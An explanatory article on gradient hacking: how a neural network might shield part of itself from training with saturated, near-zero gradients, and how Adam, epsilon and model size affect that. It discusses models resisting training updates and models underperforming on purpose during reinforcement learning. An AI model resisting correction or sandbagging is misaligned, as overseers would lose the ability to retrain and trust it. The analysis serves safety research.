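# Do Adam-style optimizers defeat protection by tiny gradients?

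## How could tiny gradients protect part of a network?

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical behaviour in which a neural network influences its own training in a way that preserves a feature training would otherwise remove. Training makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. The size of each adjustment usually depends on the gradient, which measures how much the network's error changes when a parameter moves. Part of a network might therefore survive by keeping its own gradients very close to zero. Whether that works depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments. Under the simplest rule, tiny gradients can hold a parameter almost still for billions of steps. Developers usually train large networks with Adam or a related rule instead. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which may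 undo the protection.

### How training changes a network

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss L with respect to a parameter θ, written ∂L/∂θ, is the rate at which the loss changes when θ changes slightly and every other parameter stays fixed. If the gradient is positive, raising θ increases the loss, so training lowers θ.

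Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest way to do this. At each step it takes a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples, computes the gradient on that sample, and applies

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. The step is proportional to the gradient. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of ten thousand, so does the step, and the whole idea of protection by tiny gradients rests on that proportionality.

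Computing the gradients is the job of backpropagation. A network is a chain of functions, each of which takes the output of the one before. With three layers whose outputs are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for a parameter in the first layer as a product:

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂a₃ · ∂a₃/∂a₂ · ∂a₂/∂a₁ · ∂a₁/∂θ₁

Backpropagation multiplies derivatives together, working backwards from the loss. A derivative close to zero shrinks the gradients that pass back through it to earlier layers. If ∂a₃/∂a₂ is 0.0001, the parameters of the first two layers get gradients ten thousand times smaller than if it were 1. When a parameter affects the loss by several routes, the contributions of the routes add up, so a small derivative on one route doesn't shrink the contributions of the others.

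In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this arithmetic deliberately. They wanted to release language models that outsiders could fine-tune for ordinary purposes but could not easily retrain to be harmful. They inserted an extra layer near the end of the network that computes O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h, where h is the hidden state, the vector that represents the text at that point, and W is a fixed matrix. Each of the three terms in this layer's derivative contains hW or hWᵀ as a factor, and they chose W so that both products are zero for the hidden states of a collection of harmful samples. A second module then restores the normal output, and a threshold extends the blocking to similar samples. In six combinations of model and dataset, the success rate of attacks after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. The result shows that near-zero factors can block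 learning in a modern language model. It is little evidence about whether a network could do this to itself, since people designed the layer, W never trains, and the threat model excludes attackers who remove or replace the protected part.

### What gradient hacking means

Gradient hacking is a model acting to steer or block the updates that training makes to it, and a gradient hacker is the hypothetical part of a network that does this. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described gradient hacking in 2019. He was concerned that a network might acquire a goal different from the one its training rewards, and act to keep it. In his example, the network checks whether its goal has changed and fails badly if it has, so any change to the goal would raise the loss. Richard Ngo objected in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* that a gradient reflects only the local slope. If the failure sets in at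 a sharp threshold, the gradient keeps pointing towards the threshold until an update crosses it, and once the network fails, training pushes it to stop failing. Hubinger no longer endorses the example, according to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, but people still discuss the broader idea.

Tiny gradients can protect part of a network by blocking updates to its parameters. Blocking updates requires much less than steering them, because the protected part needs no estimate of the loss and no plan for where its parameters should go, only a near-zero factor between itself and the loss. The difficulty is to have that factor and still affect what the network does. Participants in an online discussion at EleutherAI, an open research group, ran into this when they tried to build a gradient hacker by hand. Their write-up, *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, lists multiplying a subnetwork's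 output by zero as a really easy way to protect it, but notes that the subnetwork can then no longer affect anything. The group ended with no good example and no proof that none exists.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to show a network protecting itself by the method this section describes. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that sounds similar but works differently. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to underperform on purpose during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Some of these models resisted attempts to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks by not trying the actions that would have earned the reward. This changes the training data but not the optimization itself. Jang and colleagues make the same distinction and treat gradient hacking as a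 related concept. Ngo, in *Gradient hacking*, groups exploration hacking and gradient hacking under the name "credit hacking".

Some writers use the older term, "gradient hacking", more loosely. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, a post from February 2026, discusses a claim by the pseudonymous writer Janus that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus is a "friendly gradient hacker". That claim is also about what a model writes during reinforcement learning and how training then reinforces it, and it doesn't involve the size of the gradients.

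### Saturation

A network can produce a near-zero factor without any special layer. Many of its components have curves that flatten out, and a unit on a flat part of its curve is called saturated. The standard example is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its derivative is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). For large x, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is almost e⁻ˣ, so the derivative is about e⁻ˣ. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, runs from −1 to 1. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(x), which for large x is about 4e⁻²ˣ and so shrinks faster than the sigmoid's.

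| Input x | Derivative of sigmoid | Derivative of tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000008 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

None of these values is zero, but a computer with limited precision may round the smallest to zero, which is a different kind of protection.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain at least two places where this could happen. The first is attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Attention gives each position a score and passes the scores through a softmax, which converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. With two positions whose scores differ by d, the larger weight is σ(d), so a gap of 10 gives the same derivative as a sigmoid at 10. With more positions, the gap has to be wider to reach the same degree of saturation. If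 a thousand others share the lower score, it has to be about 6.9 wider (the natural logarithm of 1000).

The other place is the gated layer, which multiplies one set of values by the activation of another set. A sigmoid gate can saturate while it is open. Many recent models instead use Swish, x·σ(x), which flattens only for strongly negative inputs, where its output is also close to zero. The protected unit is then also switched off, which is a milder form of the EleutherAI group's problem with multiplying by zero. A gradient hacker that wanted to keep influencing the network would need a unit that is both flat and active, such as an open sigmoid gate or an attention weight stuck near 1. Because the output of such a unit barely responds to its input, it could hold a switch in place but could not pass on a detailed signal.

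Saturating a gate also leaves other parts of the network unprotected. Suppose an open, saturated gate σ(z) multiplies some content h, giving y = σ(z)·h. The gradient for z contains the factor σ′(z), which is tiny, but the gradient for h contains the factor σ(z), which is almost 1. Training can therefore leave the gate where it is and rewrite h, or change the later layers so that they ignore y. To protect h, the hacker would have to put it behind saturated units too, and it has no obvious way to protect the layers that read y.

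### The gate example

A case with a single parameter makes the timescale exact. Let the parameter z, called a logit because it feeds a sigmoid, control a gate whose value is σ(z), and let the loss be the gate's value:

L(z) = σ(z)

When z is large and positive, the gate is open and the loss is close to 1, the worst it can be. Closing the gate lowers the loss, so the gradient always points the right way, but its size is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), or about e⁻ᶻ for large z. At z = 10 the loss is 0.99995 and the gradient is 0.000045. The gradient can be this small when the loss is high because it measures only the slope at the current z, not how much the loss would fall if z moved much further.

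SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves z by 0.0000045 on its first step from there. The steps get longer as z falls. To count them all, note that crossing a short distance dz takes dz/(η·σ′(z)) steps, and that 1/σ′(z) equals eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ. Adding this up from 0 to the starting value z₀ gives

N = (e^z₀ − e^−z₀ + 2z₀)/η ≈ e^z₀/η

From z₀ = 10, with η = 0.1, SGD needs about 220,000 steps to bring z to 0, where the gate is half shut. Most of those steps come at the start: moving z from 10 to 9 takes about 139,000 steps, while moving it from 1 to 0 takes 44. From z₀ = 20, SGD needs about 5 billion steps to reach 0.

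Under plain SGD, a gate's logit z that starts at 20 moves by about 0.0002 in a million steps. To stay open that long, a gate must start above about z = 11.5, and a run ten times longer raises this threshold by only 2.3. A small increase in the starting logit therefore greatly extends the time a gate stays open.

The example starts with the gate deep in saturation, and SGD would have trouble putting it there. A loss of 1 − σ(z), which falls as the gate opens, has a gradient of the same size and the opposite sign, so SGD needs the same 220,000 steps to push z from 0 to 10 and the same 5 billion to reach 20. The example also leaves out that, in a real network, z is usually a weight multiplied by an incoming activation a, so each step moves z by η·a²·σ′(z). An activation of 10 makes z move a hundred times faster in both directions. A change in the inputs could also raise z without any change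 in the weights.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. The decay does not pass through the sigmoid, so saturation does not weaken it. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and the same learning rate, SGD brings z from 20 to 0 in roughly 100,000 steps. Developers often exempt some parameters from decay, particularly biases, so tiny gradients might still protect those. The plain example leaves out weight decay to show the effect of the gradient alone.

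### Two claims about flat regions

Two proposals from 2023 connect this arithmetic to gradient hacking. Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, asked readers to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none can exist under certain conditions. By their definition, the network must have a set of parameters that is not the best available, training from any nearby point must lead back to it, and some of the network's activations must compute the gradient. They also assume gradient flow, which is SGD without minibatch noise in the limit of very small steps. A saturated gate does not meet this definition because it never returns to where it started, and gradient flow will eventually close it however large z is. Flatness alone can only delay the gate's closing, which may be enough for a hacker if training stops first.

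In the comments James Payor, another writer on AI alignment, offered what he called a troll example, a network whose weights and biases are all zero. Every product in the backward pass for its weights contains a zero, so the weights do not move. Thomas Larsen replied that on most datasets a small push would get the network out of this state for good. Payor said he would look for a real gradient hacker by changing how the later computation works, through modifying attention weights or "saturating relus", in a way that "pushes around where the gradients go". He gave this as a direction to try and had not built one. A saturated attention weight has a tiny gradient, like the gate, but a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, has a derivative of exactly 1 or exactly 0, so it either passes the gradient unchanged or blocks it completely.

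In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that gradient hacking is extremely difficult against an ideal form of gradient descent, but that real gradient descent leaves some room for it. Gradient descent is sensitive to conditioning, meaning how unequal the slopes and curvatures of the loss are in different directions. A gradient hacker could therefore stay in an extremely flat region for a very long time, possibly for an entire training run. He argues that better preconditioners or second-order methods would remove the threat. A preconditioner rescales the gradient before the step, so that flat directions get larger steps than they otherwise would, and second-order methods use the curvature of the loss to do this.

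Millidge argues for the claim but doesn't test it experimentally. The gate example supports the first half, since a gate at z = 20 would stay open through any realistic run of plain SGD. The second half depends on how the optimizer rescales the gradient. Newton's method, the textbook second-order method, divides the gradient by the curvature. On the open gate both are about e⁻ᶻ in size, but the curvature is negative because the curve flattens towards its ceiling. The division gives about −1, and since the method subtracts this result, z rises by about 1 and the gate becomes more saturated. A variant that divides by the absolute value of the curvature lowers z by about 1 per step, so it closes a gate at z = 10 in about ten steps. Adam avoids this particular problem because it scales by past gradients instead of curvature.

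## What does Adam do with a tiny gradient?

How far Adam moves a parameter depends on how consistent its recent gradients are, and hardly at all on how large they are. If a parameter's gradient is one millionth at every step, Adam moves the parameter about as far as it would if the gradient were one hundredth at every step. This follows from Adam's update rule, and experiments on language models indirectly support it.

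### The algorithm

For every parameter, Adam stores two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out the update as six lines of arithmetic, which run for each parameter θ at each step t:

1. g ← ∂L/∂θ
2. m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
3. v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
4. m̂ ← m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
5. v̂ ← v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
6. θ ← θ − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Line 1 computes the gradient on the current minibatch, as SGD does. Line 2 updates m, the first moment, by keeping a fraction β₁ of the old average and mixing in some of the new gradient. Line 3 does the same for v, the second moment, using β₂ and the squared gradient. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. The square root of v̂ is the gradient's recent typical size. Line 6 divides the average gradient by that size and multiplies the result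 by the learning rate η (they suggest 0.001). Epsilon, 10⁻⁸ by default, keeps the quotient from becoming huge when v̂ is close to zero.

Lines 4 and 5 are the bias correction. Because m and v start at zero, they are too small at first. After one step, m is 0.1·g and v is 0.001·g². Dividing m by 1 − 0.9 and v by 1 − 0.999 recovers g and g², so Adam's first step is one learning rate for any gradient much larger than epsilon. Without the correction, the first step would be 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 learning rates, and with a constant gradient the steps would grow to about 6.6 learning rates by the twelfth.

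### Why the size cancels

Suppose a saturated unit multiplies all of a parameter's gradients by the same small positive number c. Then m̂ is multiplied by c and v̂ by c², so √v̂ is also multiplied by c and the ratio m̂/√v̂ doesn't change. Kingma and Ba give this argument and list scale invariance among Adam's advantages. The invariance is exact when epsilon is zero and c is the same for all the gradients that contribute to the averages.

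Adam does this calculation separately for each parameter, so c can differ between parameters. A gradient hacker would shrink only its own gradients. Normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length, would not counter this because it scales every parameter's step by the same factor. The protected parameters would still move just as slowly relative to the others.

For a gradient g that never changes, the update simplifies completely. After t steps, m is (1 − β₁ᵗ)·g and v is (1 − β₂ᵗ)·g². The bias correction turns these into g and g², and with epsilon at zero line 6 becomes

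θ ← θ − η·g/√(g²) = θ − η·sign(g)

This is sign descent, in which every parameter moves by exactly one learning rate and the gradient determines only the direction. The table compares it with plain SGD, using a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam.

| Constant gradient | SGD step | SGD steps to move θ by 1 | Adam step | Adam steps to move θ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
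| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000001 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The default epsilon would shorten Adam's step in the last row by only 1%. SGD's steps shrink down the column while Adam's do not, and this difference is what matters for protection. SGD is faster in the first row because its learning rate is a thousand times higher.

A parameter whose gradient has been exactly zero for a long time moves even further after a single nonzero gradient. With the default settings, m becomes 0.1·g and v becomes 0.001·g², as on the first step, but the bias correction has faded, so the step is about 3.2 learning rates. Momentum keeps moving the parameter over the next few dozen steps, to a total of about 32 learning rates, even if every later gradient is zero.

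Methods that compensate for tiny gradients are older than Adam. In their lecture slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky (2012) described hidden units that saturate because their weights have grown very large, so that the error stops falling. They noted that people often mistake this for a local minimum when it is usually a plateau, and that using only the sign of the gradient "escapes from plateaus with tiny gradients quickly". But the plain sign works badly with minibatches. If a weight's gradient is +0.1 on nine minibatches and −0.9 on the tenth, the weight should stay roughly where it is, but sign descent takes nine steps one way and only one step back. Their remedy, RMSprop, divides the gradient by its running root mean square instead of its current size. In this example the divisor is about 0.3 throughout, so the nine short steps and the one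 long step cancel. Adam adds a running average of the gradient itself and a bias correction.

### The gate under Adam

In the gate example, the gradient has the same sign all the way down. Adam therefore lowers z by about one learning rate per step, however saturated the gate is, and needs about

N ≈ z₀/η

steps to bring it from z₀ to 0. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of Kingma and Ba's default, this is 100,000 steps from z = 10 and 200,000 from z = 20.

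| Starting z | Gradient at the start | SGD steps to reach 0 (η = 0.1) | Adam steps to reach 0 (η = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1,600 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 220,000 | 100,000 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 33 million | 150,000 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 5 billion | 200,000 |

The number of steps needed to close the gate grows exponentially with z under SGD and linearly under Adam. With these learning rates, SGD closes the gate sooner if it starts below about z = 9.1, and Adam closes it sooner if it starts above that. To match Adam from z = 20, SGD would need a learning rate of about 2,400, which would make the updates to every parameter with an ordinary gradient far too large.

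These figures are calculated, and nobody appears to have tested them on a network. They assume that epsilon is zero, but at z = 20 the gradient is smaller than the default epsilon, so the first steps would be shorter. They also assume that the running averages keep up with the gradient, which is nearly true on this path. The gradient grows as z falls, so v lags a little below the current squared gradient, which makes the steps about 10% longer than the learning rate. The averages would not keep up if a gate saturated suddenly after a period of large gradients.

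If z is the sum of many weights times their incoming activations, Adam moves every weight by about η, so z moves by about η times the sum of the absolute activations. With 768 inputs of typical size 1 and η = 10⁻⁴, z would fall by about 0.077 per step, and a gate at z = 20 would close in about 260 steps. This assumes the same activations at every step. If they change sign between examples, the weights' gradients partly cancel and the gate closes more slowly.

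The same arithmetic makes it easier to saturate a gate. When opening the gate lowers the loss, Adam raises z from 0 to 20 in about 200,000 steps. Ordinary training with Adam can therefore saturate a gate deeply, though Adam can also undo this at the same speed.

However, Adam rescales each parameter's gradient as a whole, and one parameter can serve several purposes. Suppose a weight feeds the saturated gate and also does another job. If the other job contributes a gradient of 0.01 and the gate contributes 0.000001, Adam divides their sum by roughly 0.01. The gate's share of the step is then one ten-thousandth of a learning rate, the same proportion as under SGD. A gradient hacker that shared its weights with useful computations would therefore stay protected from its own gradient, but the gradients from those computations would move its weights.

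### Sign descent in real training

Real gradients change from step to step, so the resemblance between Adam and sign descent needs testing. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested it on two image tasks and three language tasks. They increased the batch size in stages until each step used essentially the entire dataset, which removes minibatch sampling noise. Adam's advantage over SGD grew on the language tasks, whereas it should have shrunk if it came from coping with noise.

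Kunstner and colleagues then replaced Adam with simpler rules. In full-batch training, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and did better than Adam on some problems. Normalized gradient descent also improved on SGD but levelled off earlier. This difference supports the idea that adjusting each parameter separately matters, because normalized gradient descent changes only the overall length of the step. With small batches, sign descent did poorly, sometimes worse than SGD, as the slides' example would suggest.

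Full-batch steps take a lot of compute, and Kunstner and colleagues caution that their runs may cover only the beginning of training. They compared loss curves and did not measure how far individual parameters with small gradients moved. Their evidence is therefore about the optimizer's overall behaviour and does not directly confirm the timing of the gate.

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compares the methods in a more realistic setting. Orvieto and Gower trained language models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in minibatches of 256 sequences, and tuned each method carefully. They measured perplexity on unseen text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty, so lower is better.

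| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 53.62 |
| SGD with the overall gradient length capped | 37.76 |
| Sign descent | 36.78 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 23.23 |
| Adam | 21.86 |

Sign descent with momentum, which takes the sign of the running average m, closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. That figure is somewhat inflated because capping the overall length of SGD's gradient closes about half the gap without treating any parameter differently. Measured from that stronger baseline, sign descent with momentum still closes 91% of the remaining gap. Adam still reached the same perplexity with three quarters as much training.

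Orvieto and Gower explain the difference with a formula. When β₁ and β₂ are equal and epsilon is zero, Adam's step, in units of the learning rate, is

sign(m) / √(1 + s²/m²)

where s² is an estimate of how much the gradient varies. If the gradient hardly varies, the denominator is 1 and the step is a full sign step. If it varies a lot compared with its average, the step is shorter. Size appears in this formula only relative to the noise, so a tiny, steady gradient gets the full step.

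Other work limits what these comparisons can show about SGD. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that well-tuned SGD with momentum can match Adam after the same number of training tokens if the batches are small enough. With 8 or 16 sequences per batch, SGD beat Adam on models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It fell behind as the batches grew, but caught up with enough additional steps. They conclude that SGD is very slow in large-batch training, but not necessarily bad. This fits the gate example, where SGD also succeeds if it runs for long enough.

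### Rare words

Training on ordinary language data already gives some parameters very weak gradients. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for a rare token gets little signal because few examples have it as the next token. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects training.

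They trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on a collection of Wikipedia text called WikiText-103, using a vocabulary of 50,608 tokens. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. Over roughly 15,000 steps, SGD with momentum made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam reduced the loss in every group. The same pattern appeared on text held out from training.

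Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the cause with a simplified problem. Each token k has its own parameter wₖ and loss wₖ²/2, and the total loss weights each token's loss by its frequency πₖ. Gradient descent multiplies wₖ by (1 − η·πₖ) at each step. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate η goes much above 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common token. At η = 1/π₁, the most common token's parameter reaches its best value in one step, while the parameter of a token 10,000 times rarer takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Sign descent removes πₖ from the update, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign.

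Kunstner and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified classifier in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. Under gradient flow, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(πₖ·t), where t is time. Under continuous-time sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on πₖ. The mathematics closely resembles that of the gate. When the loss falls as 1/t, the logit grows only as the logarithm of t, so each further unit of movement takes about e times as long as the one before. Sign descent moves the logit at a constant speed. The researchers acknowledge that the setting favours sign descent, because each class lines up with its own set of weights.

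To test whether rarity causes the slowdown, they changed the data in tasks where SGD normally does well. They added about 10,000 new classes with five examples each to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. When they ran gradient descent for much longer, it eventually learned the rare classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

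They do not claim that rare classes are the only reason Adam does better. In the talk *Why does Adam work so well for LLMs?*, Schmidt (2025), one of the collaborators, points out that graph neural networks also show a gap between SGD and Adam, even though their labels lack this long tail of rare classes.

Among the experiments described here, rare words are the closest natural equivalent to protection by tiny gradients. A small factor multiplies the gradient for some weights, even though changing those weights would lower the loss. SGD leaves them almost unchanged for a whole run, but Adam trains them. The small factor here comes from how often people use a word, whereas in the protected gate it comes from the network's own activations.

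A rare token produces a full-sized gradient whenever it appears, but it appears in only some batches. The GPT-2 experiment used about 524,000 tokens per batch, so a token that makes up one millionth of the text would appear about once every two batches. If a gradient appears in a fraction p of batches and is close to zero in the others, Adam's average step is only about √p times the learning rate. A saturated gate shrinks the gradient on every example, so Adam gets a steadier signal and can move the gate more easily than the rare token's weights.

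The rare-word weights, however, sit in the last layer, next to the loss, and each row belongs to one token. In a later talk, *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, Kunstner describes this imbalance as aligned with the rows and columns of the weight matrices, says that Adam fixes it "to some extent", and asks how to generalize the fix to the inside of the network. A gate deep inside a network may share its weights with other computations, in which case Adam cannot single out the gate's small gradient. Unlike a word's frequency, a gate's derivative also changes during training, sometimes abruptly, whenever z or its inputs change.

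Word frequencies also cover a limited range. In natural text, a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common of 50,608 tokens would be about 50,000 times more frequent than the rarest. Saturation shrinks a gate's gradient by a similar factor at about z = 11. The rare-word experiments therefore support the claim that Adam can train through moderate saturation. At z = 20, the gradient is several thousand times smaller again, so only the calculation supports the claim, and epsilon can no longer be ignored.

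## When does epsilon restore the protection?

Adam treats a tiny gradient like a large one only while the gradient is much larger than epsilon, the small constant in the denominator of its update. When the gradient is far below epsilon, Adam's steps shrink in proportion to it, as SGD's do, and saturation protects a parameter again. With epsilon at its common setting of 10⁻⁸, the gate example has to start at a z of about 18 or more for this to happen. In a very large model, ordinary gradients are already small, and much milder saturation may therefore be enough.

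### The threshold

For a constant gradient g, keeping epsilon in Adam's formula gives steps of size

η·|g| / (|g| + ε)

When |g| is far above ε, the parameter moves by about a full learning rate. When |g| equals ε, it moves by half a learning rate. When |g| is far below ε, the step is about (η/ε)·|g|, which is an SGD step with a learning rate of η/ε.

Some versions of Adam put epsilon inside the square root, so the step is η·|g|/√(g² + ε) and the threshold is √ε instead of ε. The table gives the step as a fraction of the learning rate.

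| Constant gradient | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 | 1.00 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ |

The same epsilon can therefore have very different effects in different formulas. In *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, Li, Dong and Lin (2025) put epsilon inside the root. They note that PyTorch, a widely used training library, puts it outside with a value of 10⁻⁸, and they treat about 10⁻¹⁶ as the matching value for their own formula. Moving 10⁻⁸ inside the root unchanged would raise the threshold from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and the gate would reach it at z = 9.2 instead of 18.4.

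Yuan and Gao (2020), in *EAdam Optimizer*, raised the threshold further by adding epsilon to v at every step. Because v is a running average, the additions accumulate to ε/(1 − β₂), which is a thousand times ε when β₂ is 0.999. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the threshold becomes √(10⁻⁵), or about 0.003, and the gate reaches it at about z = 5.8. Yuan and Gao made this change because it improved results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, one network's test accuracy rose from 55.33% to 67.45%. Developers can therefore have good reasons to raise the threshold that are unrelated to gradient hacking.

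When the gradient varies between minibatches, epsilon competes with √v̂, which includes the variation as well as the average.

### The gate with epsilon included

With epsilon in the formula, Adam takes (σ′(z) + ε)/(η·σ′(z)) steps per unit of z. Adding this up from 0 to the starting value z₀ gives

N = z₀/η + (ε/η)·(e^z₀ − e^−z₀ + 2z₀)

The first term is the number of steps Adam needs when epsilon is zero. The second is the number SGD needs with a learning rate of η/ε. The table uses η = 0.0001 and assumes exact arithmetic, so small gradients never round to zero.

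| Starting z | Steps to reach 0, ε = 0 | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 249,000 | 200,000 |
| 25 | 250,000 | 7.5 million | 250,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 1.07 billion | 300,000 |
| 35 | 350,000 | 159 billion | 366,000 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 24 trillion | 2.8 million |

The gate's gradient equals epsilon at about z = ln(1/ε), which is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 34.5 for ε = 10⁻¹⁵. Epsilon gives only weak protection at that point. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a gate that starts at z = 18.4 takes a half-sized first step, but closing it takes only about 5% longer than it would without epsilon, because the gradient soon grows past epsilon as z falls. Epsilon doubles the closing time for a gate that starts at about z = 21.5. Beyond that, each extra unit of starting z multiplies the time by nearly e.

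Even then, Adam's protection is much weaker than plain SGD's. Dividing Adam's learning rate of 0.0001 by an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ gives an equivalent SGD learning rate of 10,000, which is 100,000 times the 0.1 used for SGD in the gate example. From z = 30, SGD at 0.1 would need about 10¹⁴ steps, compared with a billion for Adam.

Epsilon slows saturation as much as it slows recovery. When opening the gate lowers the loss, Adam needs the same billion steps to raise z from 0 to 30.

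### How small is an ordinary gradient?

In the gate example, the loss changes one for one with the gate's value, so the gradient is close to 1 apart from the effect of saturation. Most parameters of a large network have much smaller gradients. One reason is gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its L2 norm exceeds a limit. With a common limit of 1 and d parameters, the root mean square of the gradient's entries is at most 1/√d.

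Clipping multiplies every entry by the same factor. Without epsilon, Adam would largely cancel this factor, but epsilon makes each entry's absolute size matter. The table's last column gives the z at which a saturated gate would shrink an entry of the listed size to 10⁻⁸.

| Parameters | Largest typical entry | Multiple of ε = 10⁻⁸ | z needed to reach ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 9.2 |
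| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,200 | 8.1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 320 | 5.8 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 4.6 |

In a model with 100 billion parameters, a gate would have to shrink an ordinary gradient only by a factor of about 300 to bring it down to epsilon, which takes a z of about 6 instead of 18. The table gives upper limits for the typical entry, which is smaller if the gradient's total length is below 1. Individual parameters can have much larger gradients.

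Su Jianlin makes a similar argument in *Adam's epsilon*, a post on kexue.fm. Su says that the total length of the gradient stays at roughly the same order of magnitude in any model that trains stably, whatever its size, so the average entry shrinks as parameters are added. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, which Su gives as a common value for language models, entries smaller than epsilon become very common once training settles. A larger epsilon therefore moves Adam closer to SGD. Su derives formulas but does not measure gradients.

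Two sets of measurements differ widely. Li and colleagues estimated that the gradient noise in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁰, averaged over parameters. Its typical deviation is therefore about 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and about a ninth of the largest root-mean-square gradient that clipping the norm at 1 would allow in this model.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports much smaller gradients. They shrank as the transformers grew and as the learning rate rose, until AdamW's default epsilon of 10⁻⁸ was large enough to make the updates too small. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports gradient norms approaching 10⁻⁸ in models with 1.2 billion parameters. If that figure describes a typical entry,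 which is how Everett and colleagues measure the size of activations, it is about 3,000 times below the limit set by clipping. An ordinary parameter's gradient would then be about equal to epsilon, so the parameter would already take only half-sized steps, and any further shrinking of its gradient by saturation would slow it almost in proportion.

Wortsman and colleagues tested learning rates up to 0.3, far above the usual rates for language models. They found that higher learning rates shrink the gradients, which may explain part of the difference. Model size alone therefore does not determine how close ordinary gradients are to epsilon.

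### Experiments that change epsilon

Everett and colleagues studied how epsilon's effect changes with network width, using transformers with 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. They compared four parameterizations, which are rules for how initial weights, fixed multipliers and learning rates change with width. In theory, hidden-layer gradients shrink as 1/√n under the standard parameterization, where n is the width, and as 1/n^1.5 under the mean-field parameterization. Their widest model was 128 times as wide as their narrowest, so its hidden-layer gradients should be about 11 times smaller under the standard rule and about 1,400 times smaller under the mean-field rule. For any fixed epsilon, the gradients will fall below it once the network is wide enough, which Everett and colleagues call epsilon underflow.

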